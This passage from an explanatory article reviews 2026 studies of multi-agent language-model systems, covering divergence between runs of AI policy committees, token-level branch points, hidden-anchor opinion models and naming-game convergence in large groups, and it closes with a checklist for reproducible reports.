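| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5-fold | 31 |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Five different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0-fold | 7 |
| Five different models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4-fold | 13 |

The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Adding roles to a committee of identical models sped up the divergence, and so did mixing models. But a mixed committee with roles diverged more slowly than a mixed committee without them, so the two effects aren't additive. Across the 12 scenarios, the committee of identical models without roles was usually the steadiest.

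Shimao and colleagues also removed the roles one at a time. In the health scenario, taking away the chair's job of summing up the discussion reduced the divergence most. The chair's estimated effect had the same direction in all five scenarios where they tested it, but the evidence was strongest in two.

Shorter memory also helped. The last 15 arguments cover three rounds of a five-member committee. Cutting the record to three arguments, less than a full round, slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where it was tried, and cutting it to one did so in both scenarios where that was tried. Short memories also helped players settle in random games. But a committee that forgets earlier arguments might make worse decisions, and Shimao and colleagues didn't measure decision quality.

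### Why a positive slope does not prove chaos

The slope resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but Shimao and colleagues use it as a practical index and rightly don't claim to have proved chaos.

Runs can drift apart even when the committee does not amplify small differences between them. If a commercial model adds a little fresh randomness in every round and the committee only accumulates it, the distance between runs grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting the same line to that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.051. Two of the four committees have slopes almost exactly equal to that value, and one has a slope well below it. Only the mixed committee without roles has a slope clearly above it.

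Random variation between runs can't explain the results on the researchers' own hardware, where reruns were identical. But the agents in those committees reread the reworded scenario every round, so their input differed slightly throughout, whereas a Lyapunov exponent compares runs of the same system that differ only in their starting points.

A difference of 0.01 in average preferences at round 3 would grow to only about 0.05 by round 20, even at the fastest measured rate in the table. The difference could change a decision only if it were fairly large early on or the committee were nearly evenly split.

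Agents in a committee also have no payoffs to gain or lose by changing their votes, so there is no Nash equilibrium for the committee to reach. The results on random games don't apply directly, because they assume a fixed table of payoffs and a known learning rule. The committee experiments are evidence about whether AI decisions repeat, which matters to an auditor even if the committees aren't chaotic.

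### How one word can change a decision

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where two runs can diverge. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change inside the model can reverse their order. The model then writes a different token, which becomes part of the record that the other agents read.

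When the researchers nudged the model's internal state at places where the top two tokens were close, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 12%. When they did this where the top two tokens were far apart, the text changed in none of the 2,560 trials. Some of the nudges were very large, and without the two largest sizes, the 12% rate falls to 3.7%.

They then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed responses. The text stayed different in all 15 cases. Preferences or decisions changed in four, and three of those ended with a different decision.

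Most nudges here have no effect because the model still chooses the same token, but an occasional nudge produces a different sentence. This differs from chaos in smooth equations, where every small difference grows. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so the results don't show how often nudges change the output in normal use. They also didn't compare the committees with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show that committees magnify such changes.

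### Pulls towards a predictable end

Other experiments suggest that conversations between models are partly predictable. When two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic, they tend to drift towards that model's typical style and behaviour, whatever the topic. In tests with seven models and 20 topics, some models also made their partners behave more like them. Claude Haiku, for example, got other models to comment more on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. But knowing the style in which a debate will end isn't enough to predict which of three policies a committee will choose.

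In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tried to predict agents' opinions. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds, each reading one neighbour's previous answer. In the classic models of group opinion, each agent moves towards its neighbours' views or back towards its own first view, so no opinion can leave the range of the initial ones.

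The agents often moved outside the range of their initial estimates. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. In 77% of all Llama runs, the agents went past the initial range by more than 0.10, compared with about a quarter of runs for the two other models tested.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden *anchor*, a belief that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its neighbour writes. If agent $i$ holds opinion $x_i$, its neighbour holds $x_j$ and its anchor is $b_i$, the opinion changes in each round by

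$$\alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b_i - x_i).$$

In 60% to 74% of runs, depending on the model, the agents' final opinions lay between their anchors, which were estimated from the recorded discussions.

Small differences between runs fade in this model, whereas in the policy committees they grew. If two runs have the same anchors but different initial opinions, and $\alpha + \beta$ is at most 1, the largest difference between their opinions shrinks by at least a fraction $\beta$ each round. The average estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.35, so at most about 12% of the difference would remain after five rounds.

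The support for this model is limited, however. When Pokharel and Dantu tested it on discussions they hadn't used for the estimates, it clearly beat the classic models only for Llama, where it accounted for 44% of the variation in the agents' changes of opinion. They acknowledge that the result rests largely on Llama, and that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than finding them inside the language model. The pull also wasn't towards the truth, since Llama's groups moved the most but reached the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, against 57% for each of the others.

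### Larger groups can be easier to predict

The best evidence for predictability comes from groups far larger than a committee. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied the *naming game*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree.

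Because running thousands of live models would have been too expensive, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. They then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities, and the results closely matched direct runs with the models. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with 11 pairs of words that often reveal social bias.

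Almost every group eventually agreed on one word, and the larger the group, the more often it was the same one. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" in these shares of runs:

| Number of agents | Share of runs that ended on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the result. In a large group, chance averages out. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, the group then follows the equation

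$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. All agents start with empty memories, so every large group starts from the same point and follows the same path. For many word pairs agreement on either word would be stable, so a group with a different starting point might end up on the other.

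Sanders and colleagues found the opposite in random games, where adding players made chaos more common. The players' interests explain much of the difference, because both agents in the naming game always gain or lose together, while chaos in the random games required some conflict. A large market of rival bidding agents therefore needn't become more predictable as it grows.

The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a few dozen agents can therefore suggest that either word might win, even if a full-sized deployment would always choose the same one.

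Tests on single agents can mislead even more. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups favoured "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

Despite the general agreement, large Llama groups failed to agree on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so the group stayed mixed. The main experiments also used identical models and only two words, and any agent could meet any other. Real groups often combine several models, and mixing models changed the results in Lee's markets and in the policy committees.

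### What a reproducible report would contain

These experiments show which details can change a result. A report on a group of language-model agents should therefore include:

- the exact model versions, hardware, numerical precision and settings for randomness, with dates for commercial models, which providers may change or withdraw
- the full prompts, including how long the agents expect the task to last and any advice about strategy
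- how the software records past rounds, how far back the record goes, and whether it shows payoffs or regret
- each agent's role and model, the order in which the agents act, and results for several group sizes
- the complete transcripts, so that others can find the point at which two runs parted
- how often each decision occurred, both in identical reruns and after harmless rewording
- the same figures for a single agent and for agents that don't talk to each other
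- the distance between runs in every round, since the slope alone doesn't show how far apart they started.

An exact replay helps check that the records are complete, but it shows only that one run can be repeated. Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models, in which case others can reproduce only how often each outcome occurs, which takes many runs to estimate. If a committee recommends an option in 12 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Even with 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 69%, barely enough to show that the committee recommends the option more than half the time.
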